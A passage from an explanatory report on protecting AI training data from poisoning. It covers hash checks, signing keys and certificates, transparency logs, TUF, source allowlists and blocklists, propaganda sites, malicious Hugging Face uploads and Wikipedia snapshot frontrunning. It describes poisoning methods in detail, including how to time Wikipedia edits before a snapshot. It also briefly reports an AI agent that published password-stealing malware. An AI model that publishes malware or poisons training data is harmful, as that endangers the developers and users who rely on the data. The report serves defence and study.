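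| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and matching the original hash | 1.1 million |

The check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, and left the developer with a third of the original dataset. As far as anyone knows, hardly any of the discarded images were malicious. A developer who downloads a dataset soon after its release, rather than five years later, should lose less. But images can change quickly. After five months, about 175 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely resembled the originals, by the researchers' measure of similarity. If all of those images had really changed, a hash check would have rejected them.

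Dead links shrink a dataset before the hash check begins. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports downloading only 99.6 million of the 128 million samples in a medium-sized DataComp collection. For OBELICS, a dataset of web documents with images, only half of the documents were fully downloadable by June 2024.

A developer who starts with billions of images may be able to tolerate these losses, but they could ruin a small or specialised dataset. The losses may also skew what remains, because a site that re-encodes all its pictures disappears from the dataset.

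The drawback of hash checks comes from websites changing their files, not from hashing itself. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) collected 37 sets of battery measurements, many from research archives that keep files as uploaded. The hosts had published hashes for 5,935 of the files, and every one matched.

Curators could avoid the problem by hosting the images themselves, but Carlini and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most large datasets, for the same reasons that curators publish lists instead of images. Perceptual hashes would keep more of the images with harmless changes, but an attacker could adapt a poisoned image to match. A curator could also download everything again each year and publish new hashes. This would recover many of the lost images, but unless someone inspected the changes, the curator would also be approving whatever the new owners of expired domains were serving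 that day. Carlini and colleagues conclude that avoiding the loss will require new kinds of defence.

### Honest maintainers, curators and downloaders

Carlini and colleagues say the hashes give perfect protection against split-view poisoning if the maintainers who publish lists of addresses, the curators who publish snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, and the tools that download the data can all be trusted. They specifically assume that no insider or intruder has poisoned the list.

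The check can fail if the list or the download tool is compromised. Someone who controls the maintainer's account can replace both an address and its hash, so that the poisoned image matches. They can also change a caption, such as "a red fishing boat", without changing the image or its hash. A signature on the whole list would expose edits made on the hosting site by an outsider, but not edits by someone who could sign the new version. A compromised download tool could falsely report that every image matched.

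An honest maintainer can also hash poisoned content if the attacker changes the website before it is collected. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who place text on other people's web pages before a crawler copies them. A hash computed at collection would then confirm only that the attacker's text had arrived unchanged. The second attack in Carlini and colleagues' paper also alters content before it is hashed, by timing edits to Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot.

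To guard against dishonest maintainers, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of addresses, captions and hashes. The log would make it hard to send a poisoned list to one developer and a clean list to everyone else, and would let outsiders look for false captions over time. However, it would not stop a maintainer from publishing the same poisoned list to everyone, and the poisoned entries would remain until somebody noticed them.

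## Who holds the signing key, and what happens when it is stolen

A signature on a curator's list shows only that somebody used a particular secret key. The developer still has to find out whose key it is and whether anyone else has a copy.

### Tying a key to a name

Suppose the hospital group that sells X-rays emails its public key to a developer. An impostor could send a similar email with a different key. To rule this out, the hospital group can get a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks identities and vouches for keys. A certificate in the usual format, X.509, contains the group's name, its public key, a serial number, the certificate's start and end dates, and its permitted uses. The authority signs all of this with its own secret key.

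The developer then needs the authority's public key. Operating systems and browsers come with root certificates from authorities that their makers have approved. An authority uses its root key mainly to sign intermediate certificates, and uses the intermediate keys for the daily work of signing customers' certificates. To check the hospital's dataset, the developer follows the chain downwards:

- The key in the root certificate verifies the intermediate certificate.
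- The key in the intermediate certificate verifies the hospital's certificate.
- The key in the hospital's certificate verifies the manifest.

VAMP ties keys to publishers in this way, and Stokes and colleagues assume that the certificate authorities are secure. That assumption failed in October 2026 for eMudhra, a certificate authority. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that eight of eMudhra's intermediate certificates had weak secret keys. The public key in such a certificate is a fixed starting point on a curve multiplied by a secret number, which should be far too large to guess. The security researcher Scott Helme reported that one of eMudhra's secret numbers was four.

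Anyone could work out the keys from eMudhra's public certificates, without breaking into the company. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) explains that an attacker with a single website's key can impersonate only that site, while an attacker with an intermediate key can sign certificates for any site. Six of the eight certificates were for issuing website certificates and two were for code signing, according to *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026). An attacker could therefore have posed as a dataset's download site even if the supplier had never dealt with eMudhra. A developer can reduce this risk by recording which authority, or which exact key, each supplier uses and rejecting any other.

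### Certificates that last ten minutes

An ordinary signing certificate may last a year or more, and the supplier has to guard the secret key for all of that time. Sigstore, one of the signing options in OpenSSF's format for models, avoids this by using a new key for every signature:

1. The signing tool generates a pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or GitHub.
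3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account for ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the file, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and deletes the secret key.

The developer later checks that the log recorded the signature within the ten minutes and that the account is one the hospital uses. The account check is easy to forget, but without it anyone with a Google account could produce a signature the developer would accept.

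A thief who breaks in a month later finds no key, but can steal the login instead and use it to obtain new certificates until the hospital regains control of the account. The developer also depends on the login provider, which could in principle impersonate any of its users.

### A stolen key, day by day

Suppose the hospital has an ordinary one-year certificate and a thief copies its secret key on 10 April. The thief can sign anything as the hospital, including altered X-rays, an invented dataset or a manifest that gives a false origin. They can also backdate a signature by setting their clock back.

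The thief can't change files that developers already have. To deliver new ones, the thief needs the key and a way to upload files, such as the hospital's account on a hosting hub. A supplier who keeps the signing key and the upload password on the same computer loses this protection.

The thief releases altered X-rays on 2 May, and the hospital discovers the theft on 20 May. It asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. The authority adds the serial number to a signed list of revoked certificates and can include the date the key became unsafe. The developer's software has to fetch this list or ask the authority about that certificate. Some software skips this step, or proceeds if it gets no answer. eMudhra revoked all eight of its certificates, but Keyfactor's *eMudhra CA Key Compromise* (2026) reports that software makers across the industry issued updates to put the revocation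 into effect.

Revocation doesn't help a developer who trained on the altered X-rays between 2 and 20 May. It also casts doubt on the hospital's genuine signatures, because a developer can't tell from the signature alone whether the hospital signed a dataset in March or the thief signed it in May and dated it March.

Trusted timestamps solve that problem. When the hospital makes a signature s, it sends the hash of s to a timestamp authority, which adds the time t and returns

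τ = Sign(timestamp authority's key, H(s) ‖ t).

The thief can get a timestamp too, but only for the actual time. After the revocation, the developer accepts a signature only if it has a trusted timestamp from before 10 April:

| File | Signer | Date on signature | Trusted timestamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original X-rays | Hospital | 1 March | 1 March | Accept |
| Older X-rays | Hospital | 1 February | None | Reject |
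| Corrected labels | Hospital | 15 April | 15 April | Reject |
| Altered X-rays | Thief | 1 March | None | Reject |
| Altered X-rays | Thief | 2 May | 2 May | Reject |

The developer rejects two genuine files, which the hospital has to check against its own records and sign again with a new key. The rule also requires the hospital to know when the theft happened, but victims often know only when they noticed it. Developers will accept some forgeries if the hospital chooses too late a date, and reject more of its genuine work if it chooses one that is too early.

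Developers can keep their own evidence of which version of a dataset they had before the theft. They can sign the dataset when they receive it, as the NSA recommends, and add a trusted timestamp to the signature.

### Finding forgeries in a public log

The hospital took 18 days to notice the forgery because it could not see what other people signed with its key. A transparency log makes those signatures visible. Browser makers already rely on such logs for website certificates, and Sigstore runs one for signatures.

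The log is a Merkle tree that grows as people add entries, and its operator regularly signs the latest root. Anyone can ask for proof that a particular entry is in the tree, or that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. The operator therefore can't delete or alter an old entry without producing a root that fails the check. Each entry is also timestamped, so the log can serve as a timestamp authority if its clock is reliable.

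If the hospital publishes four datasets a year and finds a fifth entry in the log on 2 May, it knows that somebody else has its key. This works only if developers reject signatures that are missing from the log, because otherwise the thief would leave the forgery out. The hospital also has to check the log. A large company can automate this, but a university group that releases a dataset every few years may not think to check.

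A dishonest operator could show one log to the hospital and another to developers. To prevent this, independent organisations called witnesses can check that each new root extends the last and sign it themselves. The log still reveals a forgery only after the forgery is released, so a developer who can wait a week before training on a new dataset gives the supplier time to object.

### Dividing authority among several keys

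The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates, limits what a thief can do with any one key. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What the role signs | Usual place for the key | What a thief can do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the files | Offline if possible | Nothing without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
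| Snapshot | The current version number of each signed list | Often online | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | Online | Hold users on an old version until other signed files expire |

*TUF's timestamp role shows that a release is current. It is separate from the timestamp authority described above.*

Every signed list has an expiry date, perhaps a day away for the timestamp file and a year away for the root file. Without expiry dates, an attacker who controlled a download server could keep offering last year's X-rays after the hospital had corrected false labels in them, because the old signature would still be valid. With TUF, the developer's software stops accepting the old release once its timestamp file expires, unless the attacker also has the timestamp key.

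The root keys stay offline, for example on hardware devices in separate safes, because their holders need them only a few times a year. If a thief steals the targets key, the root holders sign a new list of trusted keys that includes a replacement, and the developer's software stops accepting the old key.

A role can also require several signatures. With a threshold of 3 of 5, a thief who has two of the keys can sign nothing, and the owners can lose two and still publish. If each key had an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least three would be

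10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. But this calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. If all five signers keep their keys on laptops that the same IT department manages, one break-in there could expose all five. TUF simply collects separate signatures from separate keys. In threshold cryptography, by contrast, each person holds a share of one key, and enough of them together produce a single ordinary signature.

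### What dataset publishers use

All these measures come from software and website security, and few have been applied to datasets. The known users of OpenSSF's format sign only models, and VAMP is a research system. Publishers who sign their dataset commits on Hugging Face generate their own keys, and Hugging Face ties each key to an account without a certificate authority or a transparency log. Dahme suggests publishing a dataset's Merkle root in an append-only log, so that any later change to the dataset can be detected.

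The NSA recommends that developers use trusted certificate authorities and keep their training data in a signed, append-only database. It tells them to verify the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database for changes.

No large dataset hub appears to use TUF, although the design would suit one. The hub could hold the root keys and let each publisher sign only for its own folder. TUF's signatures expire, which suits software projects that release new versions regularly, but a research group may publish a dataset once and then disband, leaving nobody to renew its signature. The hub could renew it instead, but then an intruder at the hub could do more harm.

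### When an attacker can calculate the key

Most signatures in use rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public one instead of stealing it. The NSA therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training datasets. Dahme adds that a model's records may matter for a decade or more, and warns of attackers who "harvest now, forge later" by archiving signed manifests until they can forge new ones, though a forger would need only the public key. Old signatures could remain useful if a log had recorded them before such computers existed, because the log's Merkle tree depends on hashes, which quantum computers weaken far less.

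Dahme signs manifests with ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. In simplified form, the public key is a grid of numbers A and a list t = As + e, where s and e are secret lists of small numbers. Finding s would be ordinary algebra if e were not added, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with e included, even on a quantum computer. A signature in the version Dahme uses takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for common elliptic-curve signatures, but the difference hardly matters when the supplier signs only one manifest.

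On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a faster quantum attack on some lattice-cryptography problems of this kind. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the gain appears only at sizes far larger than those in the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that against ML-DSA the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, though the group expects it to improve. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

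The older signatures may be the more urgent problem. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's expression of confidence seems to cover only Anthropic's published work.

The agencies didn't name the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people thought, because a new NSA advisory singles them out but accepts larger curves and RSA. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, since NSA's earlier guidance already preferred those alternatives. Garrett's evidence supports Valsorda's inference. The earlier guidance excluded both 256-bit curves and 2,048-bit RSA, but the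 new advisory allows 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems. Chrome is also about to stop accepting intermediate certificates that use the 256-bit curve P-256.

A supplier choosing a key now should use ML-DSA if its tools support it. If they don't, it should use the larger elliptic curves or 3,072-bit RSA that Valsorda suggests as a stopgap. The developer must also stop accepting the old keys. Hurst notes that adding a new root certificate doesn't protect against forgeries under the old one while software still accepts both.

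### When the right person signs the wrong data

Developers and suppliers can contain a key theft because the thief's signatures differ from the owner's. They come after the theft, the owner doesn't recognise them in the log, or too few keyholders have signed. None of this is true when the hospital's authorised signer signs mislabelled X-rays. The certificate is valid, the timestamp is correct, and the log contains the entry the hospital expects. In 2020, the software company SolarWinds similarly signed an update without knowing that intruders had added code to it.

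A signature threshold can stop one dishonest employee if the other signers examine the data. A signer who compares the new labels with the previous version might notice two hundred changed diagnoses. But if the signers compare only hashes, or if an intruder changed the labels before anyone at the hospital saw the originals, all five could sign the altered labels in good faith.

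## Trusted-source lists, registries and supplier certificates

A developer who has verified a signature knows whose key signed the dataset but still has to decide whether to accept that supplier's data. Most web pages have no signature, so the developer has to judge them by little more than their address.

A developer using an allowlist accepts data only from the suppliers on it. A blocklist excludes specific sources, usually because someone has identified them as hostile, and allows all others. A registry is a service that stores or indexes datasets under identified publishers and sets conditions for entry. A developer who relies on a registry lets the people who run it make part of the decision about which sources to accept.

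| Source | Allowlist | Blocklist | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital group the developer has vetted | Accept | Accept | Accept if it has registered |
| A known propaganda site | Reject | Reject | Reject if the registry has banned it |
| A new website that nobody has assessed | Reject | Accept | Accept if it meets the entry conditions |

An allowlist protects better against new sources, but language model developers commonly use blocklists for web text because nobody could vet millions of sites one by one.

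Registries differ in what they require of publishers. A strict one could check company records and require a signing key. On Hugging Face, anyone can open an account and publish, so a publisher may be identified only by a username. A developer who accepts anything on the site is in effect using a blocklist, and depends on someone finding harmful files and Hugging Face removing them.

Trusting a whole platform is also too broad. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, reported that the operator of a malicious software package distributed malware from Hugging Face and stored stolen data in private datasets there. A developer can avoid this problem by approving only a single account or, better still, one version of one dataset.

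### Admitting one supplier

Suppose a small publisher offers a developer its newspaper archive in Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia. The publisher isn't on the developer's allowlist.

1. The publisher applies, giving its legal name, its public key and an account of where the articles came from and who has edited them.
2. The developer confirms the publisher's identity through a channel that the applicant didn't supply, such as a phone number in the national company register.
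3. The publisher certifies that it knows of no compromised data in the archive.
4. The developer inspects a sample, ideally with the help of someone who reads Latgalian, and investigates anything odd before storing the data.
5. The developer adds the publisher to the list. The entry gives the key, the dataset, the permitted use and the date on which the approval expires.
6. The developer signs the archive as it arrives and records its origin in a database.
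7. A year later, the developer checks whether the publisher still has the same owner, web domain and key, and compares the newest articles with the old ones before renewing.
8. If the publisher has closed and a stranger has bought its domain, the developer removes the entry, rejects new deliveries and uses the database to find everything that arrived after the sale.

The certification, inspection and signing on arrival follow the joint guidance the NSA and its partner agencies issued in May 2025. The rest is ordinary supplier vetting, which another developer might do differently. Removing the entry keeps out new articles but does not affect a model already trained on the old ones.

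### The 2025 joint guidance

The NSA and its partners tell developers to use only data from authoritative sources as far as possible, but leave each developer to decide which sources are authoritative.

The signed, append-only database that the agencies recommend should also record the path each item has taken. This is meant to stop any single person or company from altering the data unnoticed, and to help trace malicious changes to their source. For example, if a developer permanently crops an image, the cropped version should be added as a new entry with a note of the change. The agencies accept that developers sometimes need to delete old material, so a strictly append-only database won't always be practical.

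In the guidance, certification means a promise about the data itself, unlike the certificates that tie a key to a name. The agencies say developers should "strongly consider" requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their products are free from known compromised data. They want curators to start the process by certifying, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it.

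The hospital can truthfully certify that it knows of no compromised data even if an intruder has changed two hundred diagnoses, provided nobody there has noticed. A certificate gives the developer someone to hold responsible and may encourage the supplier to check more carefully, but it adds little evidence about the X-rays. The agencies also suggest that curators describe their filtering methods and supply test results, which would give the developer something to check.

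For data crawled from the open web, the agencies concede that judgements about which domains to trust are "ad-hoc and insufficient". A crawled dataset has no trusted curator to notice malicious edits and no original version to hash, and a web page can change completely between visits for legitimate reasons. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Large developers need so much text that they are unlikely to follow this advice, but a hospital or bank training a small model could.

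The OECD notes that NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, also assesses the limitations of each defence. NIST (2025) warns that removing toxic content from training data may make a model worse at recognising harmful content and less able to generalise. A developer who uses a blocklist to exclude every propaganda site might therefore make its model worse at recognising propaganda.

### Legal requirements

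The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, to guard against data poisoning, but leaves the method to them. Article 15(5), as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, calls for measures, where appropriate, "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on the training data. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. A developer might comply with an allowlist, filters and tests, or some combination.

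The paragraph first requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". This clearly covers an intruder at a supplier, but it may not cover a supplier's employee who has permission to edit the data, although the later sentence on poisoning is not limited to unauthorised third parties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of applying these provisions, and its findings are meant to inform the technical standards that will spell them out.

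An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment delays the part of the Act containing Article 15 until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which gives developers more time to prepare. The delayed part does not include Article 55, which sets a separate cybersecurity duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

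Some blocklists have a more specific legal basis. The EU has banned the broadcast and distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets since March 2022, and its code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to exclude known piracy sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking the sanctioned outlets from the model's training data as a legal obligation. That may go further than the ban, which the paper describes as covering broadcast and distribution.

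### Blocking the Pravda network

The best-known target of such blocklists is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that seems to publish mainly for AI models rather than human readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 sites in the network and linked it to at least 207 provably false claims, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Investigators cited by Bergmanis and colleagues found that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

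The network began in April 2022, and the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. A developer who relied on VIGINUM's findings would have had no reason to block these sites for the first 22 months. The agencies also suggest that developers accept a claim from the open web only if it appears on many different sites. A claim repeated on 150 related sites like these would pass that test, so the developer would have to count independent owners rather than sites.

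TildeOpen is one of the few models whose developers have described blocking the Pravda network. It has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Its developers filtered the data with public and custom blocklists, which included sanctioned domains and the Pravda sites, but still found Russian text with strong anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and discarded the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

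The result shows that the blocklists missed a good deal, but it does not show how much they helped. Measuring that would have required training a second model without the lists, which would have been very expensive and which Bergmanis and colleagues did not do. They also did not test the finished model for bias, and they warn that it may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

NewsGuard found in March 2025 that ten chatbots, when asked about the Pravda network's claims, repeated them about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

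Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions asked. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to label it disinformation. In their own test, almost all the citations came from questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. They conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little.

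Neither study can show whether a blocklist would protect a model's training data, because the chatbots could search the web. In the smaller study, almost all the citations of Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot, which may have found the pages in a live search rather than in its training data.

A public sanctions list has no effect on a model or its search tool until the developer applies it, so a source can also stay in use long after governments have listed it. The US and the EU both sanction the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the think tank Demos tested models from five companies on 50 of the group's claims, and all five sometimes cited it favourably. About 17% of answers endorsed its material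 or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model tested. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* describes a similar test in which nearly one in five answers about the war in Ukraine referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, some of them banned in the EU.

### Bad content on acceptable sites

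Blocking a web address doesn't block the claims published there. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites as sources. A developer who blocks the network but accepts Wikipedia may still train on a sentence that uses a Pravda article as its source.

Reader comments are another way in. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced those comments with poisoned text in their own copies, then ran the pages through the kind of processing that developers use. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters, which included blocklists of web addresses. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page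 succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one page in 750, which would be a larger share of the documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. An allowlist of domains would have the same weakness wherever an approved site publishes comments, because the developer has vetted the site's owner but not the commenters. Poisoned advertisements didn't work because the crawler doesn't extract their text.

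In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist text in an earlier version of Dolma. Developers deciding whether to exclude such text by domain face a problem similar to the one posed by poisoning. In a random sample of 200,000 documents, one AI model flagged 390 as extremist and a second confirmed 217 of them. Mattheis, an expert on extremism, then read 30 of the confirmed texts and judged only ten to be extremist, though another six contained hate speech. The researchers thought some domains were worth filtering out but concluded that domains were of limited use for screening documents in advance.

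### Malicious publishers on Hugging Face

Evidence about known malicious sources is clearer on Hugging Face, because each file belongs to a named account. The November 2026 cases involve models rather than datasets, but the same accounts can publish both.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by the security company JFrog. On 24 November, an AI agent used a new account to publish a fake language model containing code that steals passwords. Five hours later, the account had been renamed and offered a second malicious model, for which Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The only victim JFrog found was the agent, which had leaked its own keys while testing the first model.

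The account kept its permanent identifier when its name changed, so a developer would have needed to block the identifier rather than the name to stop the second model. The operator could have avoided this block by opening another account, which takes only a few minutes.

Two days later, a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports finding five malicious models from two publishers, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were still online the next day. The scan looked for instructions or programs hidden in one common file format, so it may have missed other kinds of malicious model.

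One of the publishers, Mir2k, waited before activating its attack. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that both of Mir2k's models had a malicious program hidden at the end of the file. Their chat templates, the scripts that format each conversation, were clean at first. On 26 November, four days after creating the repositories, Mir2k replaced the templates. The models then began each reply with a command that would install the hidden program if the user ran it. A developer who had checked only the templates, approved the publisher and later downloaded an update would have received the malicious version. Approving an exact version by its hash prevents this, though the developer then has to check every update.

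The other publisher uploaded three identical copies of its model under different names. A developer could block all three with one hash, but the publisher could evade that block by changing a single byte.

An allowlist of established publishers would have kept out all of these accounts. Even a rule against new accounts would probably have stopped Mir2k, which accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Attackers could respond by opening accounts months in advance. Mir2k had already created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other companies to release.

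### The costs of a list, and the case for one

Vetting a small supplier can take as long as vetting a large one, so a developer may decide that a Latgalian archive of five million tokens isn't worth the trouble. But Bergmanis and colleagues had only about ten million unique tokens of Latgalian text, compared with 397 billion of English. Rejecting the archive would deprive a Latgalian model of the equivalent of half the Latgalian text they had, while losing five million tokens would hardly affect an English model.

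There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. TildeOpen doesn't cover Welsh, Basque, Catalan or Galician, which its developers attribute mainly to a shortage of good text, not to their blocklists. They acknowledge that their strict filtering of Russian may have removed social and cultural nuances found in sources such as forums. Discarding whole topics also removes honest writing about them, including Russian writing that opposes the war. If data voids explain why chatbots cite propaganda, a list that excludes small but reliable publishers could make the problem worse.

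Lists also go out of date as websites change hands, companies merge and employees who held signing keys leave. A domain can stay on an allowlist after a hostile buyer takes it over, or stay blocked after its new owner has cleaned it up. Expiry dates help by prompting someone to review each entry, but the work grows with the list.

The most serious objection is that approval makes a supplier worth attacking. An intruder who controlled the Latgalian publisher's archive had no easy way to reach the developer until the publisher joined the list, after which the intruder's articles would arrive from an approved source. If many developers share a list or rely on one registry, a single break-in can reach all of them. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, although Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering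 with public datasets.

Suppose a developer has 40 approved suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If being on the approved list doubles each supplier's risk to 2%, the chance rises to about 55%. With 400 suppliers at 1% each, it would be about 98%.

Defenders of lists can use the same figures. A developer with 40 suppliers is far less exposed than one with 400, even if each of the 40 attracts twice as many attacks. An attacker who could once have published a web page and waited for a crawler now has to deceive a reviewer or break into a particular company, which takes more resources and carries a greater risk of getting caught. The NSA and its partners apply similar reasoning to Wikipedia, where one analysis estimated that attackers could poison 6.5% of the content by editing pages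 just before a scheduled snapshot. They suggest taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits until editors have reviewed them, so that an attacker has to keep a false edit in place for longer. They admit that this depends on curators noticing the edit, and that curators may miss subtle ones.

A short list also leaves the developer with less to inspect. With 200 hours a year for checking sources, a developer could spend five hours on each of 40 suppliers, but only about seven seconds on each of 100,000 websites. Five hours is enough to call the publisher, read a sample of its articles and compare them with last year's. This helps only if the developer does the checks, and a supplier's place on the list is a tempting reason to skip them.

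## Why a compromised supplier's data passes every check

A successful check shows only that the holder of a particular secret key signed exactly these bytes. The hospital group's mislabelled X-rays pass because neither signing nor verifying depends on whether the diagnoses are correct.

The check is still worth running. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone altered a delivery after the hospital signed it, and a separate 1% chance that someone altered it before. A delivery that passes the check carries a 1% risk, compared with about 2% for one that is never checked. A longer hash or a stronger signature can't reduce the remaining 1%, because data poisoned before signing passes as reliably as sound data.

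### The same change before and after signing

In the example of the four vehicle recordings, relabelling the third from truck to car changed the Merkle root from R to R′. Whether the developer's check catches this depends entirely on when it happens:

| | Change after signing | Change before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Root the supplier signs | R | R′ |
| Root the developer rebuilds | R′ | R′ |
| Result | Mismatch, so training stops | Match, so training goes ahead |

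Checking the third recording on its own doesn't help, because the false label leads to the signed root R′.

Dahme counts a compromised labelling firm and a malicious insider among the possible attackers, and writes that signing every stage "eliminates the trust assumptions exploited by both attacks". That is true if an outsider edits the labels after the firm has signed them. But if the firm signs false labels, the developer still has to trust it as much as before. Signing every stage still helps an investigation, because it shows, for example, that a truck was already labelled "car" when the labels left the firm.

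### Ways into a legitimate supplier

An insider needs no special technique. A data manager at the hospital who has permission to correct diagnoses can also falsify them the day before a release. The people who maintain a supplier's website may have even more power. On Wikipedia and its sister sites, interface administrators can edit the JavaScript that runs in visitors' browsers. According to *Interface administrators and trusting trust* (NYKevin, 2026), a malicious interface administrator could in principle do almost everything the site reserves for other roles.

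An intruder can get the same access with a stolen password or through a software flaw. If the hospital's export program signs whatever is in the database on release day, the intruder only has to change the database before then. This is easier than stealing the signing key, which the hospital may keep on a separate device.

An attacker can also bribe an annotator, or get hired as one. A careless annotator who accepts every suggested label will also accept the false ones, though without intending to poison the data. Having several people label each item helps. If three annotators vote and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.03%.

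Finally, the material may already be poisoned when the supplier collects it. An attacker might subtly alter a photograph before it reaches the annotators, who then label it honestly and correctly. The supplier then signs it along with the rest of the data.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia is the best-measured example of poisoned material collected in good faith. Its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead publishes periodic snapshots, which many language models train on. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential Google model from 2018.

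Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps the text that was on a page when it was copied. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get false text into the snapshot, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

The attacker has to know when the program will copy each page. At the time of the study, Wikimedia took snapshots of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and published their progress live. Several copying jobs ran in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in order, and the whole process took nearly a day. The speed changed little from one snapshot to the next, so the time for article i was roughly

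t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev),

where t_0 is the start of the new snapshot and "prev" marks the times from the previous one. If the program reached an article 6 hours and 10 minutes into the last snapshot, and the next one starts at midnight, it should reach the article at about 06:10.

Snapshots don't record when the program copied each article, but anyone can infer it from the public edit history. If the snapshot includes an edit from 06:02 but not one from 06:40, the program copied the article between those times. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. Carlini and colleagues estimated past copying times to within 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed.

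An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early gives volunteers time to undo the change. To measure that second risk, the researchers searched 18 months of edits for the standard phrases that volunteers use when reverting a page. About 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. The researchers then looked for the best adjustment, a, to the predicted time. They calculated the share of edits that would get in as

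A(a) = average over all articles of (chance that nobody has reverted the edit by the latest possible copying time) × (1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time, otherwise 0).

The highest value was 0.065, which is the source of the 6.5% estimate in the NSA guidance.

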